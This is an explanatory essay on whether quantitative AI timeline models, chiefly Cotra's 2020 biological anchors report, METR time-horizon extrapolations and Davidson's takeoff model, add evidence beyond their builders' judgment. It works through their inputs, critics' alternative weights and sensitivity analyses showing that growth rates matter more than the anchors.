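# Do quantitative AI timeline models add evidence beyond their authors' judgment?

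## What a timeline model is and what the charge of tuning says

An AI timeline model is a calculation that turns stated inputs into a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches some level of ability. Some models forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Others forecast something narrower, such as AI that could replace all of an AI company's programmers. Prediction markets and surveys of researchers also provide dates, but a model lays out the steps that lead to its forecast. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, that models of computing power increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI. They want outsiders to challenge these models as hard as they challenge climate and macroeconomic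 projections.

The builder of a timeline model chooses many of its inputs by judgment, sees the resulting date, and can then change the inputs. Critics say the model therefore produces the date its builder already believed. Judging that charge requires knowing how the calculation works and where judgment enters it.

### From inputs to a date

The basic method is old. By the account in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the work of a forecasting group, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the number of operations per second in a human brain and in 1988 forecast human-level AI for 2010. In 1999 Moravec moved the date to 2040. Later modelers mostly count the computation that goes into training an AI, in units of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. They estimate how much computation an AI of the chosen ability would need, project how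 much a leading developer will have in each future year, and read off the year when the two meet. If the available amount grows by the same factor every year, the whole thing fits on one line:

years = log10(required / current) / log10(yearly growth factor)

Suppose the AI needs 10^34 FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23, so the gap is a factor of 10^11. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes a growth factor of 3.6 a year to the biological anchors report of 2020, the best-known model of this kind. The logarithm of 3.6 is about 0.556, so closing the gap at that rate takes 11 / 0.556, or just under 20 years, which gives a date of about 2040. Each further factor of ten in the requirement adds 1.8 years.

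That is a single date, but a forecast needs probabilities. The builder supplies them by giving a range for the requirement. If the builder thinks there is a 10% chance that 10^29 FLOP would be enough and a 50% chance that 10^34 would, the model gives a 10% chance of the AI within 11 years and a 50% chance within 20. In fuller models the growth rate also has a range, and a computer draws thousands of combinations and counts how many produce the AI by each year. Either way, the final probabilities are calculated from the builder's own.

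The quantity on both sides of the comparison is usually effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance. If better methods let a developer match last year's AI with half the computation, each FLOP counts double. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has separate terms for the FLOP that a dollar of hardware performs in a year and the effective FLOP that each raw FLOP is worth. The studies Epoch AI cites estimate that the required computation halves every 9 to 16 months, so algorithms alone multiply effective compute by between 1.7 and 2.5 a year. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which gives an early estimate of the total, estimated that effective compute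 for the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018, with better algorithms contributing a factor of 25 and raw computation a factor of 300,000.

An estimate of effective compute depends partly on the modeler's choices. Gains from a new algorithm can depend on the scale of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of the computation used, so any single multiplier is the function's value at one chosen scale. A modeler who writes "algorithms improve threefold a year" has already chosen a scale and a test of when two AIs count as equally capable.

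### Time horizons in place of brains

The older models are weakest in their estimate of the computation required, because nobody has shown that an AI trained with a brain's worth of computation would do what a brain does. Sarma and colleagues list this link among the models' assumptions. Newer models extrapolate measured performance instead, most often the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI completes with a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%.

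Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, developed the measure at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, timed skilled people on most of them, and ran each AI about eight times on each task. For each AI they then fitted a curve:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and equals one half at zero. When t equals h, the AI succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% time horizon. This horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days.

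A month of human work is about 167 hours, which is 91 times o3's 110 minutes, or six and a half doublings. At 207 days per doubling, reaching a one-month time horizon would take 3.7 years from o3. The AI Futures Project builds a longer calculation on the same trend. It estimates how much effective compute would be needed for an automated coder, an AI that could replace all of an AI company's human programmers, by extrapolating the time horizon as effective compute grows.

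Time-horizon models no longer rely on a comparison with the brain, but they still require a guess about which time horizon is long enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project says it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters who count doublings also treat every tenfold increase in time horizon as the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data with 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

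### Degrees of freedom and tuning

Psychologists faced a version of this problem before AI forecasters did. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for decisions that an experimenter leaves open until the data are in, such as how many people to test, whom to exclude and which measurement to report. In roughly 30 articles on reaction times, they found that some researchers excluded responses faster than 100 milliseconds, while others used cutoffs of 150, 200 or 300. Each cutoff is defensible, so a researcher can choose whichever gives the better result.

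To measure how much harm this does, they simulated experiments with no real effect. The usual statistical test should give a false positive in 5% of such experiments. Freedom to choose between two outcome measures raised the rate to 9.5%, and four common freedoms together raised it to 61%. They also ran a real experiment on 20 undergraduates and found a statistically significant result that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people nearly a year and a half younger, according to their dates of birth.

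According to Simmons and colleagues, the behavior is "not the by-product of malicious intent" and requires only an ambiguous decision and a person who prefers one answer to another. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that it doesn't even require repeated attempts. A researcher who runs only one analysis still has the problem if different data would have led them to a different and equally reasonable analysis. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when the questions concern health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, since one can say that men are more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, since one can say that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher sees nothing improper in the analysis they ran and doesn't notice the others they could have run.

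Modeler degrees of freedom are the choices of inputs, weights, formulas and adjustments that the builder of a forecasting model could reasonably have made differently. Tuning means changing those choices, knowingly or not, until the output looks right to the builder.

It is easy to tune a model in good faith. Imagine a builder who expects the AI in about 2035. The first run gives 2060, which seems wrong, so the builder checks the inputs and finds a real mistake. Fixing it gives 2046. A second check finds an outdated growth rate, and correcting that gives 2036. That looks right, so the builder stops checking and publishes. Every change improved the model, but the builder only looked for mistakes that made the date too late, and stopped when the remaining errors happened to add up to the expected answer. Someone who expected 2060 would have published the first version. Gelman and Loken's version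 also applies. The formula is simple enough that an experienced forecaster can sense which way an input will move the date before running the model, so even a builder who runs it once may have steered the result.

The comparison with psychology has one limit. Simmons and colleagues could measure how much flexible analysis raised the false-positive rate because they knew the rate should be 5% when there is no effect. Timeline models have no such baseline, and AI will arrive only once. A critic can therefore show how much freedom a builder had in making a model, but can't compute how often that much freedom produces a wrong date.

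A builder's sense that a date "looks off" can also help find errors. A model that put human-level AI in 1990 would contain an error, and its builder would be right to look for it. But it is a mistake for the builder or a reader to then count the model as independent evidence for a belief that helped shape it.

### Three claims in one charge

A critic made the charge bluntly in a December 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, had recalled going through the spreadsheet behind the biological anchors report, changing each parameter to a value that seemed more correct, and getting a median of about 2030 instead of the report's 2050. The critic replied that if the same method can give either date, Kokotajlo should admit that "the intuition comes first and then you hunt around for parameters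 you ...". Kokotajlo answered that, as far as one can tell, playing with the model had changed the intuitions, but granted that people in general fit models to their intuitions and said that intuition keeps a central role in the group's own forecasts.

The two of them were partly arguing past each other, because the charge bundles claims that need different evidence:

1. The builder had enough freedom to reach very different dates.
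2. The builder used that freedom, knowingly or not, to reach a date already believed.
3. The output therefore adds nothing to the builder's own judgment.

Anyone with the spreadsheet can check whether a model leaves its builders room to tune its forecast. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Even an input with data behind it can leave a lot of room. The group's 2026 update includes a small model of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, which assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today, the doubling time at 5 months and the level for an automated coder at 20, so the model forecasts an automated coder in about 21 months. But the evidence on today's uplift runs from 1.04, the low end of a METR study, to 4, the average in a survey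 of staff at the AI company Anthropic. With the other two inputs fixed, 1.04 gives about 44 months and 4 gives about 13. Kokotajlo has sensible reasons for choosing a value in between, since METR thinks its own figure is too low and the staff probably overestimate, but someone else could reasonably weigh those reasons differently.

Reviewers can check a claim of tuning by listing every choice in the model, changing the inputs one at a time to see which move the date, and trying other shapes for the curve. These checks could also clear a model of the charge. If every defensible set of inputs gave a date within the same three years, it would hardly matter which date the builder had hoped for.

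A model can't show whether its builder tuned it to reach a date they already believed, because two people could publish identical spreadsheets even if one had believed the date for ten years and the other was astonished by it. The evidence has to come from outside the model, from forecasts the builder made before it existed, early drafts, the order in which the builder set the inputs and saw the results, and cases where the model changed the builder's mind. Testimony helps a little. In the 2026 update, the forecasters write that subconscious bias toward their existing views may have affected their parameters, that they tried not to look at results while choosing them, and that one of them did look at the simplified uplift model's results before setting the uplift parameters. This is unusually candid, but they are still reporting on biases they say they might not notice.

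The claim that the output adds nothing doesn't follow from the other two. Suppose a builder is set on 2030 and works backwards. To get from 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to 10^34 in 2030, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 12.6 every year. The builder has tuned the model to fit the date, but has also turned a vague conviction about that date into a definite claim about a growth rate, which a skeptic can compare with the record. A model can also add nothing without being tuned, as when a builder never looks at the output while choosing the inputs but simply guesses the required compute.

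So the claim that the output adds nothing depends on two further questions. The first is what the model is for. The AI Futures Project presents its model partly as a way of setting out a judgment openly, and a model built for that purpose doesn't fail by agreeing with its author. The second is whether the builder would have been just as likely to publish the same date if the truth were different. If so, the date is not evidence, however honestly the builder reached it.

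## Listing the choices: the biological anchors report of 2020

Checking a model for tuning starts with listing everything the builder chose. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020; TAI is short for transformative AI) is a good model to practice on, because Cotra, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explained nearly every choice and often said when one was a guess. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post releasing the report, she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux" and that she hadn't pinned down many of the inputs.

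Cotra's first choice, which doesn't appear in any spreadsheet cell, was to forecast when a developer could afford the computation to train a transformative model and use that as a stand-in for when such a model would exist. One reason to accept the stand-in, given in Epoch AI's summary of the report, *Grokking bioanchors*, is that many successful AI methods were decades old and only became competitive once researchers had enough computation to run them. But Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, raised the possibility in *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary for lay readers, that a developer who can pay for a training run may still lack the necessary researchers or a workable training task.

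### From a brain to a training run

Cotra started from the computing power of the human brain. Joe Carlsmith had put it between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second in an earlier report for Open Philanthropy, and Cotra took 10^15 as her central value. She assumed that a transformative model would run on ten times as much, 10^16, to allow for AI designs being less efficient than brains.

The computation needed to train the model then follows from a formula:

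training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model uses per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a human does in one second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, and K × P^α is the number of examples the model has to learn from. From her reading of the evidence on existing networks, Cotra estimated α at about 0.8 and K at about 1,700. H is the horizon length, the amount of experience in each example.

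With Cotra's central values, the model has 3 × 10^14 parameters and so needs about 6.5 × 10^14 examples. If each example takes 8.8 subjective hours, or 32,000 seconds, at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, training takes 10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10^14 FLOP, or about 2 × 10^35. Cotra multiplied whole probability distributions instead of single values and got a median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP for this case, which is within a factor of ten of that figure.

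The brain estimate, F, affects the result of this formula both directly and through the number of parameters, which Cotra got by dividing F by about 30. A tenfold larger F therefore also means ten times as many parameters, and the training computation goes up by 10^1.8, or 63 times. Cotra also chose the divisor of 30, which by her own account of existing networks and plausible running speeds could have been anything from 0.1 to 1,000. That range allows between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters.

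Cotra had the most trouble with horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change made to the model during training was an improvement. For a model that predicts the next word, a second or so may be enough. For a model that has to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, Cotra thought it might be years, because natural selection tested that ability in animals over whole generations. METR's time horizon is a different quantity, which measures what a finished AI can do.

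Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought that anything from one second to several years was plausible. She illustrated why with an example in which a fixed share of the training goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what remains goes to skills ten times as long, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80%, but 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer, if it is 20%. She began the project leaning towards long horizons and ended it very unsure, so she divided the range, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, into three bands with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year.

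### Six anchors and their weights

Those bands give three of the report's six anchors, which are known quantities used to guess how much computation the AI will need. The other three come more directly from biology. Cotra gave each anchor a median computation requirement under 2020 methods and weighted it by her probability that it was the right one. She also gave each its own rate of algorithmic progress and a limit on the total gain from that progress.

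| Anchor | What it is based on | Median FLOP | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, examples of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
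| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, examples of hours to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, examples of weeks to years | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| None of these | | Higher than all six | 10% | | |

Anyone rebuilding the model should copy the weights from Cotra's own text, because Epoch AI's summary swaps those for the short and long horizons, listing 15% for short and 20% for long.

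The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. At 10^15 FLOP per second, that comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thought this far too low, since it was only ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. AI systems also needed far more training than people do. GPT-3, for example, had been trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. She therefore multiplied the figure by 1,000, again "somewhat arbitrarily". One comparison had found that human technology cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make than its natural counterparts, so her multiplier was at the low end of the evidence she cited.

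For the evolution anchor, she multiplied a billion trillion creatures, each with a brain like a nematode worm's, by 10^4 FLOP per second and then by 10^16 seconds of evolution, which gives 10^41 FLOP. She made no adjustment here, although she believed that engineers could improve on natural selection in fairly obvious ways, such as using smaller populations. She had spent the least time on this anchor and might have undercounted evolution's computation, so she left the figure alone as an "easy fudge" to compensate. She also noted that a large reduction would have put the evolution anchor below the long-horizon one, which seemed strange to her because evolution is supposed to be the less efficient process. This was a sensible check on whether the anchors were consistent, but it also meant that she was setting an input by looking at the result it would produce.

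Cotra's evolution estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which the creatures would evolve. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes her as saying that it was "less clear" whether the model's own computation would outweigh the environment's, though she still thought it likely. The post argues that such hedged statements don't justify using the anchor as an upper bound.

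The genome anchor is an example of how evidence could affect a weight. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, roughly 400,000 times fewer than the number of parameters in Cotra's brain-sized network. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's. Cotra reasoned that if the genome set the number of parameters, training a model smaller than a mouse's brain to learn new video games as fast as a person would have cost only $2 million to $3 million in 2020, compared with about $200 million for an ordinary network. Nobody had trained such a model despite various attempts, so she counted this as substantial evidence against the anchor. She still gave it a 10% weight, mainly because the genome might indicate how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long horizons.

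Cotra set the weights starting from the largest computation requirement. She first put a 90% probability on evolution's computation or less being enough with the methods of 2020, and then 80% on the long-horizon requirement or less being enough. She divided most of that 80% among the four anchors that required less computation, by how plausible each seemed. The long-horizon and evolution anchors got what was left of the 90%. She wrote that the division depends on "intuitive priors" that vary from person to person.

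Unusually, she also said how far a reasonable person could depart from her figures. She thought 25% for "none of these" would be defensible but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%. She gave a combined 80% to the long horizon hypothesis and those requiring less compute, but could see someone giving them about a third.

Cotra made one more adjustment, based on an economic argument. If 10^24 FLOP were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already, because the AlphaStar run cost only about $1 million. Cotra therefore removed all probability below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP, left the probability above 10^27 unchanged, and reduced the probability in between on a sliding scale. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and barely changed the other anchors. The argument is good evidence against the lowest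 values, but it doesn't settle whether the sliding scale should stop at 10^25 or at 10^27, which depends on how much companies would have spent on an idea few of them believed in.

The combined distribution was still very wide. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* describes it as giving non-negligible probability to anything from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP.

### What a developer could afford

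The other half of the model projects how fast algorithmic progress lowers the compute requirement and how fast the affordable amount of compute rises. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra says that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component.

Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. The same paper reported a halving every 13 months for software that solves a standard set of optimization problems. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the report, read an older study of six fields as consistent with halving times anywhere from 13 to 36 months.

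Cotra assumed slower progress than the main trend, with the requirement halving every 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor. Her reasons were plausible. Researchers could work directly on improving an image classifier's score but not that of a transformative model that didn't yet exist, and such a model might need progress on several separate problems at once. But she said there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust and that some readers would adjust in the other direction. Over 20 years, halving every 16 months cuts the requirement by a factor of about 33,000, halving every two years by about 1,000, and halving every 3.5 years by about 50. Actual progress was then much faster than she had assumed.

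The ceilings on algorithmic progress get less attention than the rates, but they matter as much in the later years. The medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, allows a 1,000-fold gain with a halving every two years. If the ten halvings start in 2025 and keep a steady pace, they run out in 2045, so algorithmic progress stops reducing this anchor's compute requirement several years before the report's median date. The measured trends could inform the rate, but a trend that hasn't yet flattened can't be used to estimate the ceiling.

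For the remaining inputs, Epoch AI reports that Cotra assumed the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She expected spending on the largest training runs to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She took that limit from past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

After 2025, falling prices multiply the affordable computation by 1.32 a year, and rising budgets multiply it by 1.41. Better algorithms add another factor of 1.41 on the medium-horizon anchor, so effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.6 a year. Astral Codex Ten attributes a higher factor, 3.6, to the report. Faster growth in spending before 2025 may explain some of the difference.

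Cotra's published result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She assumed it wouldn't arrive this century if none of the anchors was right. According to Epoch AI, she rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also thought the model overestimated the chance of arrival by early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and underestimated the chance by late dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI by then. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

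### Hobbhahn and Lin on the anchors

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that the forecaster Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. Karnofsky defended it in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Two other critics worked within the model's framework and examined its inputs.

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn changed as few inputs as possible and got a median of 2036 instead of 2052. He gave the evolution anchor 3% because he thought modern training methods are far more efficient than natural selection, and engineers can build in human knowledge and skip large parts of what evolution had to discover. He cut the genome anchor to 1% because he saw no good reason to translate bytes of DNA into network parameters. He moved most of that weight to the lifetime anchor (10%), the short horizon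 (24%) and the medium horizon (35%), put 17% on the long horizon, and left 10% for none of them.

Cotra had already made much of the case against both anchors. She was "quite skeptical" that researchers could soon design anything like a genome, and she listed ways to do better than evolution. She and Hobbhahn disagreed about how much weight to give a doubtful anchor, and neither had a measurement to show whether it should be 10% or 1%.

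Hobbhahn also objected to the brain estimate underlying the anchors. People learn from little data and can't copy themselves to practice in parallel, so he argued that human brains may have to be larger than an AI would need to be. He set the model at about a third of the brain's computation, while Cotra had set it at ten times the brain's. His model is therefore about 30 times smaller, and because the training requirement grows with almost the square of model size, it falls by a factor of several hundred. The objection is reasonable, but like Cotra's original choice, it depends on an analogy. Her observation that human technology usually performs worse than nature supports a larger model.

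He also thought the cut at low levels of computation went too far, since a model only a little beyond those of 2022 might be transformative. And he noticed that Cotra had entered the rates for prices and algorithms as single values. This is easy to miss, because a reader who sees probabilities at the end may assume that every input had a range.

Hobbhahn wrote that he collected his disagreements with the report before seeing how they changed the date, and that he would have argued for later dates if they had implied them. One disagreement did imply a later date, because he assumed that the price of computation would fall a little more slowly than the report did, halving every 2.8 years. By December 2023 he thought that assumption was probably a mistake.

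Jennifer Lin questioned the weight that Cotra gave to being wrong altogether. Lin's *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. She gave reasons to doubt that the AI designs of the time could reach general intelligence just by growing. She also questioned the evolution anchor's role as a backstop, which assumes that developers with enough computation could always repeat evolution's search. Someone would have to specify what to search through, and nobody knew how to specify a space broad enough to contain a general intelligence but narrow enough to search with as much computation as evolution used.

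In the discussion below the review, a commenter summed up the dispute as a difference in priors about whether the brain has some "special sauce" that current methods lack and an imitation of evolution might miss. Lin gave this a probability of about 50%, Cotra gave it about 10%, and the commenter thought even 5% was generous. Lin agreed with this description. Cotra had said she couldn't see anyone defending the figure Lin gave. Lin argued that as long as this number was a free parameter, it could matter more than everything else in the model, and that people who thought it was large would be mostly unmoved by the rest of the calculation.

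### The inventory

One table lists all the inputs. Its last column gives alternatives that Cotra, her sources or her critics considered reasonable. The exceptions are the ceiling on algorithmic gains, the point at which prices stop falling and the cap on spending, where different values would need only a different guess about the distant future.

| Choice | Cotra's value | Evidence available | What else was defensible |
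|---|---|---|---|
| What to forecast | When the training run is affordable | Old methods succeeded once computation was cheap | A later date, to allow for building and deploying the AI; Hobbhahn guessed 0 to 4 years |
| Brain's computation | 10^15 FLOP per second | Synapse counts and firing rates | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Model's size against the brain | 10 times | Comparisons of technology with nature | About a third (Hobbhahn) |
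| Parameters | 3 × 10^14 | Ratios in existing networks | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Horizon length | Three bands from 1 second to 32 years | Animal generation times, existing training tasks | Any average in that range |
| Adjustment to the lifetime anchor | 1,000 times | AI's appetite for data, costs of human technology | Up to 100,000 times |
| Adjustment to the evolution anchor | None | Known inefficiencies of natural selection | A lower requirement |
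| Weights on the anchors | 5, 20, 10, 30, 15 and 10% | Arguments about plausibility | About a third on the long horizon or cheaper (Cotra); 1% on the genome (Hobbhahn) |
| No anchor right | 10% | Machine learning had already matched some evolved skills cheaply | 25% (Cotra); about 50% (Lin) |
| Cut at low computation | Full below 10^23, none above 10^27 | No company had built transformative AI | A weaker cut (Hobbhahn) |
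| Algorithmic halving time | 2 to 3.5 years | Halvings every 13 to 36 months | 16 months or less |
| Ceiling on algorithmic gains | 100-fold to 100,000-fold | Past trends don't fix one | Higher or lower |
| Price of computation | Halves every 2.5 years, up to a million-fold fall | Hardware price trends | Every 2.8 years (Hobbhahn); an earlier or later end |
| Spending | Doubles every 2 years after 2025, up to 1% of GDP | Past megaprojects | A higher or lower limit |

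Several rows contain more than one choice. Each of the six anchors has its own weight, halving time and ceiling, which makes 18 numbers, not counting the probability that none of the anchors is right. Many inputs have a spread as well as a central value.

### Moving weight between anchors

Cotra had many choices to make in building the model, but some of them may hardly affect the date it gives. A simplified version is enough to test how much the weights on the anchors matter. In this version, each anchor has a bell curve around its median, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. A dollar buys 10^17 FLOP in 2020, which is Cotra's own rough figure. The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, when GDP is $24 trillion and growing 3% a year. Each of her trends continues until it reaches its ceiling, then stops abruptly.

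This version gives a 9% chance of an affordable training run by 2031, 50% by 2049 and 75% by 2100, which is close to the published 10%, 2052 and 78%. The spread of the bell curves is a guess, but using two or four factors of ten instead moves the median by only a year. Changing nothing except the weights then gives these medians:

| Weights | Median date |
|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2049 |
| 10 points moved from the long horizon to the short | 2045 |
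| 10 points moved from the short horizon to the long | 2053 |
| Medium horizon only, with 10% still on "none of these" | 2047 |
| "None of these" raised to 25%, the rest reduced in proportion | 2057 |
| A third on the long horizon or cheaper, with evolution raised to 57% | 2074 |
| "None of these" raised to 50% | After 2100 |

Moderate changes to the weights have little effect on the date. Moving ten points, half the short horizon's weight, shifts it by only four years, because the medium-horizon anchor sits near the middle of the distribution and the others largely offset each other. Astral Codex Ten likewise observes that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the full model's estimate. Someone who wanted the model to produce 2035 couldn't easily have done so by making small changes to the weights.

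Larger changes to the weights can move the median by decades. A weighting that Cotra said she could understand someone choosing gives 2074, 25 years later than her own. With Lin's 50% on "none of these", the chance by 2100 falls to 42%, so the model has no median this century. Changing the weights can therefore push the date back much further than it can bring it forward.

Cotra's own alternative settings covered a similar span. Along with her best guess, she published an aggressive and a conservative version of the whole spreadsheet, with medians of about 2040 and 2090.

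Hobbhahn's revision can be split in the same way. Replacing only Cotra's anchor weights with his moves the simplified model's median from 2049 to 2045. His full set of changes moved the report's median 16 years earlier. Most of the difference between their dates therefore came from the size of the model and the rate of algorithmic progress, even though the anchors gave the report its name and were the subject of much of the debate.

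## Finding which inputs set the date

Changing the anchor weights and watching the median move is a small sensitivity analysis. In a full one, a reviewer picks an output, such as the median date, and gives every input a low and a high value that an informed person could defend. The reviewer then reruns the model, changing one input at a time, and ranks the inputs by how far they moved the output. Often only one or two inputs can move the output much within their defensible ranges, which is hard to see from a long list of the model's inputs.

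### Why growth rates matter more than anchors

The one-line formula, which divides the gap in orders of magnitude by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, shows how this happens. Starting from a gap of 11 orders of magnitude and growth of 3.6 a year, a few changes give:

| Inputs | Years from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Gap of 10^11, growth of 3.6 a year | 19.8 |
| Requirement ten times smaller | 18.0 |
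| Requirement ten times larger | 21.6 |
| Growth of 10.7 a year | 10.7 |

A tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by just under two years, or by about one year at the faster growth rate. Tripling the growth rate moves the date nine years earlier. A modeler who changed only the requirement would have to lower it by a factor of more than 100,000 to move the date that far.

The requirement enters the calculation once, but the growth factor multiplies the available computation every year, so a twofold error in the yearly growth factor becomes a thousandfold error after ten years. The usual defense of rough estimates is that their errors partly cancel, which doesn't work here because the same error is repeated each year. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, describes that defense using Fermi estimates, which multiply several guessed quantities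 together. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, some too high and some too low, the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five.

An input's effect also depends on how uncertain it is, and Cotra's anchors were very uncertain. Their medians ran from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, a difference of 13 orders of magnitude, or 23 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year. The short and long horizons alone are seven orders of magnitude apart, or more than 12 years. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, therefore overstated his case when he argued in 2026 that the differences between the horizon lengths matter little in a calculation that spans twelve orders of magnitude. The anchors had little effect on the median only because they largely offset each other.

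*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* objects to taking comfort from that. Its example is an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of aliens sharing their technology. The two might cancel out, but a prime minister would still doubt the rest of the forecast. This is a fair reason to distrust how Cotra arrived at the anchors, but it doesn't change the arithmetic, in which the late date comes from the growth rates.

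### Davidson's model and the measured rates

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy kept Cotra's probabilities for the training requirement but replaced her steady trends with an economic model. In that model, research spending drives progress in algorithms and hardware, with diminishing returns, and AI that can already do some of the research speeds up the rest.

To work out when AI would start to help, Davidson estimated how much more effective compute an AI needs to perform all cognitive tasks than to perform 20% of them, weighted by economic value. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million was plausible. His model's median for AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks was 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's. Both models used the same requirement, so the ten-year difference came entirely from other changes. Davidson allowed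 for higher spending on the largest training run, counted AI's contribution to research, and considered that developers might automate everything sooner by running weaker AI on an enormous number of chips.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where anyone can change the model's inputs. In 2025 John Crox compared those inputs with growth rates that Epoch AI had since measured. Alexander applied the comparison to Cotra's report as well. The table gives yearly multiples, so 1.3 means growth of 30% a year.

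| Component | What the forecasters assumed | What Epoch AI measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | Fast growth until 2025, then 1.41 (Cotra) | Close to the forecasts, according to Alexander |
| Computation per dollar | 1.32 (Cotra) | Close to the forecasts, according to Alexander |
| Length of the training run | Left out | Included |
| Physical computation (the three above multiplied) | About 2.8, implied by the two rows below | 3.6 |
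| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The forecasters' total of 3.6 is probably too high. Cotra's trends after 2025 multiply to about 2.6 on the medium-horizon anchor, and Crox put the figure for Davidson's original model at about 2.5. At a factor of 2.5 a year, the 11 orders of magnitude would take nearly 28 years.

Using the table's figures, replacing only the forecast rate of algorithmic progress with the measured rate shortens the 19.8 years to 12.0. Replacing only the forecast growth in physical computation with the measured growth shortens them to 16.4. This supports Alexander's conclusion that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to the dates forecasters were giving in 2026.

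According to Alexander, Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. The growth rates account for only part of the change to 2030. Crox also estimated that AI systems in late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That estimate, combined with Davidson's assumptions about how automation rises with effective compute, lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32.

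Davidson's preferred settings gave a date of 2040. The new growth rates alone moved it to late 2034, the lower requirement alone to 2032, and both together to late 2028. Crox then built three scenarios with dates from 2026 to 2035, averaging about 2030. He considered anything from 1% to 10% possible for the share of research tasks and acknowledged that the figure was hard to ground in data. The AI Futures Project likewise reports that Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated data.
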